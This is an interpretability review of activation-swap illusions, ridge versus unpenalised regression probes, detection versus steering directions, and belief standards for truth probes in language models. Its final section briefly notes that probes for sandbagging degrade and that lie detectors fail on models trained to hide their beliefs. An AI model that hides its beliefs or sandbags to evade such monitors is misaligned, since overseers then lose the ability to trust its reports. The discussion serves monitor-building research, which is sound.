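Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how a swap can produce the right output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. It turns the input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes the output as

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

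The third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, though changing it would affect the output.

Now swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third value completely. Suppose the original input is 1 and the other is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their readings along v differ by 4/√2. Adding this multiple of v to the original gives

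(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1),

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The idle first value supplied the difference between the inputs, and the swap passed it to the second value, which is normally silent. Swapping either value alone would have changed nothing.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to someone, the model continues with "Mary". The model relies partly on which name comes first, so the researchers tried to make it answer "John" by swapping activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They searched for a direction both among the neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream after that layer. A shift of 100% in the table means the model's average preference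 for the correct name has disappeared.

| What they swapped | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction among these neurons | 47% | 4% |
| Same direction, without the part that has no effect on its own | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |

Swapping activity along one direction among the neurons had a large effect, although swapping the activity of all the neurons together did not have the intended effect. This is possible because the layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the part of a direction that can't affect later computation and checking whether the rest still works.

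Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that a good direction can fail this check. In the copying network, swapping only the third value correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. The output step can read only part of this direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and using that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5.

That calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. It gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the good one does worse. Makelov and colleagues' implementation instead scales the shortened directions back to length 1, and both then give 5. Neither version of the check correctly separates the good direction from the misleading one in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden values would reverse the two directions' roles. They argue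 that a real model is different, since such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to count as a discovery. The swap along the neurons' direction changed only 4% of the answers, while their own alignment searches on the Alpaca model had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of GPT-2 share this task, so a part that removes half of the preference is important even if the answer stays the same. Both groups accept the arithmetic, so a successful swap can't be treated as proof of how a model normally works. Comparing that swap with a swap of the whole component is a simple further check.

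Even an ordinary swap between two activations can create one that no text would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its center. They found such departures from the natural activations with each of the three common methods they tested, including alignment search.

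A departure from the model's usual activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. Even one that does is acceptable if the researcher claims only that a push changes the output. It becomes a problem when the researcher wants to know how the model normally produces that output. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations to the alignment search. This reduced the departures in a model with 7 billion parameters without making the swaps less accurate.

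### Why a good fit can favor quiet directions

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain how the fitting procedure alone can produce a direction that the model does not use. They consider regression probes for a quantity such as a birth year, fitted to n examples after centering both the activations and the target.

Describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components. These coordinates are uncorrelated in the data, so when the squared error is multiplied out, the terms that combine two different components add up to zero. Each component's weight can then be found separately. If z is an example's coordinate along one component, f is its target value and w is the weight, the quantity to minimize is

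Σ (wz − f)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w Σ z² − Σ zf + λw = 0,

and solving for w and dividing by n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so λ is zero and the weight is the covariance of z and f divided by the variance of z.

Now take a component that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample its covariance with the target won't be exactly zero. Its typical size is σ_z σ_f / √n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Without a penalty, the typical weight is therefore

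σ_f / (σ_z √n),

which grows without limit as the component gets quieter. The table compares such a component with a useful one that has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, for n = 8,000 and a target with a standard deviation of 1.

| | No signal | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 2 |
| Covariance with the target | 0.00011 | 1 |
| Weight with λ = 0 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Weight with λ = 10,000 | 0.00009 | 0.19 |

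Without a penalty, the meaningless component gets more than four times the weight of the useful one. The large weight hardly affects the probe's predictions, because the meaningless component varies by only 0.01. With a weight of 1.12, it changes the reading by about 0.01, while the useful component changes it by about 0.5.

The effect on an intervention is much larger. With only these two components, the probe's direction is 77 degrees away from the useful component. If two people's activations differ by 4 along the useful component, a swap along the probe's direction changes that coordinate by only 0.19, about 5% of the difference. A real model can have thousands of quiet components, and the swap then changes the useful coordinate by almost nothing.

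### Birth years and a toy model

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", about people born between 1900 and 1999. They read the activation at the end of the name in layer 8. For each direction, they swapped the activation's value along it between two people, then compared the model's average predicted decade digit with the second person's true decade. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference, in decades.

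| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe's prediction error of 0.07 means that it explained 93% of the variance in the data it was fitted on, since the target has a variance of 1. Swapping along its direction gave an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as doing nothing. The ridge probe predicted less accurately but roughly halved the intervention loss. Its direction was also close to the one found by alignment search, which was not optimised for prediction. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would be almost perpendicular.

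The control was still far from complete, since a loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical error of about two and a half decades. Emneby and colleagues edited only one token in one layer, and the model may also use information from elsewhere.

They then checked whether the heavily weighted low-variance components might affect the output in combination. An alignment search restricted to the 100 components with the largest weights found no direction that changed the output. However, the ridge probe wasn't simply following the highest-variance components, since it mostly ignored the largest, which had a variance of 25,570.

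Ordinary held-out testing would have exposed the bad probe in Llama. When Emneby and colleagues fitted it on 80% of the prompts, its error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's error was nearly the same on both sets, at 0.27 and 0.28.

It would not have done so in their second test, which used a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, the network has to track the probability of each state, and the probes read these three probabilities.

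| Probe on the toy model | Error on held-out sequences | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without a penalty | 0.0004 | 0.214 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0049 | 0.002 |

Here the unpenalised probe predicted new sequences more than ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, but shifting the model's activations along its directions had almost no effect. Over 91% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight was on one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. The probes used in the interventions were fitted to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise can't explain the result. Emneby and colleagues don't explain why such low-variance components carry any information about the target.

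They advise choosing λ by its effect on interventions, but this requires knowing what the output should become. Gurnee and Tegmark instead chose the ridge penalty for their space and time probes by prediction error. The derivation covers only regression on continuous quantities, whereas most truth probes are logistic. It shows that a probe without a penalty is likely to miss what the model uses, but doesn't show that adding a penalty will fix this.

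### The best detector and the best push

For yes-or-no concepts, a very large penalty brings the probe's direction close to the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from the covariance-corrected probe to the difference in means, in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Earlier comparisons, such as Marks and Tegmark's, pushed the model with different strengths along different directions. Sadeghi and Becker instead measured how much each push changed the model's next-word probabilities after neutral sentences, and compared directions when this side effect was equal.

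Detection worked best with a penalty about equal to the average variance within each class, while steering worked best with one 10 to 316 times as large. The best penalty was larger for steering than for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, the effect of steering was measured by how far it raised the true answer's probability relative to the best false one. Steering with the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference in means.

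The direction that best detected truth had some effect when used for steering, but a weak one. For positive and negative reviews, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. Much of that advantage came from using different texts for fitting and steering. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

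They also moved directions from one model to another with linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred differences in means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 pairs. The three models therefore seem more alike in the directions that read a concept than in the directions that change it, although errors in the maps may explain part of the gap.

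### Erasing a truth probe in Minerva-7B

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) reports a more extreme separation in Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English. The model usually corrected a falsehood when the prompt stated it and then asked for the truth. But when a question about something else took the falsehood for granted, the model went along with it for 18 of 25 facts.

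They intervened on 25 cases in which the model gave a false answer although the correct name was detectable in its middle and later layers. They erased various directions in layers 19 to 29 and counted how often the correct answer returned.

| Erased direction | Correct answers restored |
|---|---|
| The false name | 11 of 25 |
| The true name | 0 of 25 |
| An unrelated word | 0 of 25 |
| A random direction | 0 of 25 |
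| A linear probe for false premises | 0 of 25 |

The probe, trained on 640 prompts about other facts, was 77% accurate. Erasing its direction changed the model's text in only three cases. Davide and Collovà conclude that decoding a property does not imply control over what the model writes.

The general conclusion is right, but this test doesn't show that the model doesn't use the truth direction. The probe worked best at layer 10, and its accuracy was only about 61% in the layers where the direction was erased. The model may have used the information before those layers. Edits to the last two layers of Othello-GPT had no effect, probably for the same reason.

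Erasing is also an odd way to test this direction, because if the model uses it to recognize a false premise, removing it should make the model less likely to correct the premise. A better test would start at layer 10 and either strengthen the direction or replace its value with the one from a prompt where the model corrected the falsehood. The false name is an easier target for erasing, because a model that can't represent a name will have trouble writing it.

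### Tracing what feeds the probe

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, worked backwards from the probe. They replaced a model's neurons with sparse features, each active on few texts, so that they could trace how much each feature contributes to the probe's reading and, separately, to the score of the model's next token. Then they removed features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or in both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B.

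| Removed features | Toxicity reading | Next tokens changed | Truth reading | Next tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, Palit and colleagues removed more than half of the probe's reading without changing any predicted tokens. They conclude that the model uses largely separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to choose its output. The separation was weaker for truth. Removing features found only in the probe's trace changed a quarter of the tokens, and the features that mattered most to the reading also affected the output. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing these probe-only features left the truth reading unchanged, so the test provides little evidence about that model.

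The separation is partly a result of the method, which puts features in the probe-only group because they contribute little to predicting the next token. Looking only at the next token can also miss features the model uses later. For example, a model reading a report of harassment may predict "removed" whether or not it represents the quoted words as toxic, but use the information that they are toxic several sentences later.

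### Standards for a belief

Researchers often describe a truth direction as representing what the model "believes". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for counting a representation as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

To pass the **accuracy** test, a probe's readings should mostly be right on subjects where the model ought to have learned the facts. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and mostly false ones couldn't. But the test requires questions with settled answers, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

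**Coherence.** If a truth probe reads high for "Paris is in France", it should read low for the negation and about the same for a paraphrase. Its readings should also be consistent for combinations of statements. Researchers can check this without knowing which statements are true. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so the probe should read high for one and low for the other. But coherence isn't enough to show that a probe reads truth, because a probe that reads "believed by most Westerners" can be about as coherent.

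**Uniformity** requires the same probe to detect truth in statements about cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently in each domain, but then nobody could read its beliefs in a new domain.

**Use.** The model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write.

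Testing whether a model uses what a probe reads is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If an edit to the model's activations changes "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". A belief doesn't determine what comes next in this way, because an honest speaker and a liar can share a belief and say opposite things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing the effects on advice. For example, a model might have to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If shifting its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the probe's direction towards false makes it recommend the newspaper, the direction functions partly as a belief. Marks and Tegmark's intervention meets this standard in a much narrower sense, because it changed only whether the model labeled a statement true or false.

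A direction can also meet one of the four requirements but not another. In Emneby and colleagues' birth-year test, the direction with the greatest effect on the output explained only about 31% of the variance in birth year.

### Whether a detector needs the model to use anything

Someone who only wants to detect false statements may not need the model to use what the probe reads. A barometer can predict a storm without causing it, and a probe could work the same way if its reading keeps its relationship with truth. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* likewise accepts that probes can show what information is available, however it got there.

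This reply works only if the correlation holds when the data changes, and for many truth probes it has not. Early truth probes failed on negated sentences, probes for bias and sandbagging got worse without passages that mentioned the behavior, and Cooney's lie detectors did much worse on models trained to hide their beliefs. All of these probes had performed well on the kind of data their developers started with.

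The regression formula shows another way a correlation can fail. The quiet component in the example had a weight of 1.12 and did no harm while its standard deviation was 0.01. If a new kind of text raised its standard deviation to 0.5, the component would add noise of about 0.56 to a reading whose useful part varies by 0.5. With the ridge penalty, it would add less than 0.0001. A penalty is therefore useful for a monitor even if nobody intends to steer the model.

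Evidence that a model uses a direction gives some reason to expect the direction's correlation with truth to hold on new data, because a feature the model uses in many situations is less likely to be an accident of one dataset. But a model can use a direction that isn't a good detector, as with the difference-in-means direction in Sadeghi and Becker's tests. A developer who wants a monitor still has to test the direction on negations, new subjects and models given a reason to lie.
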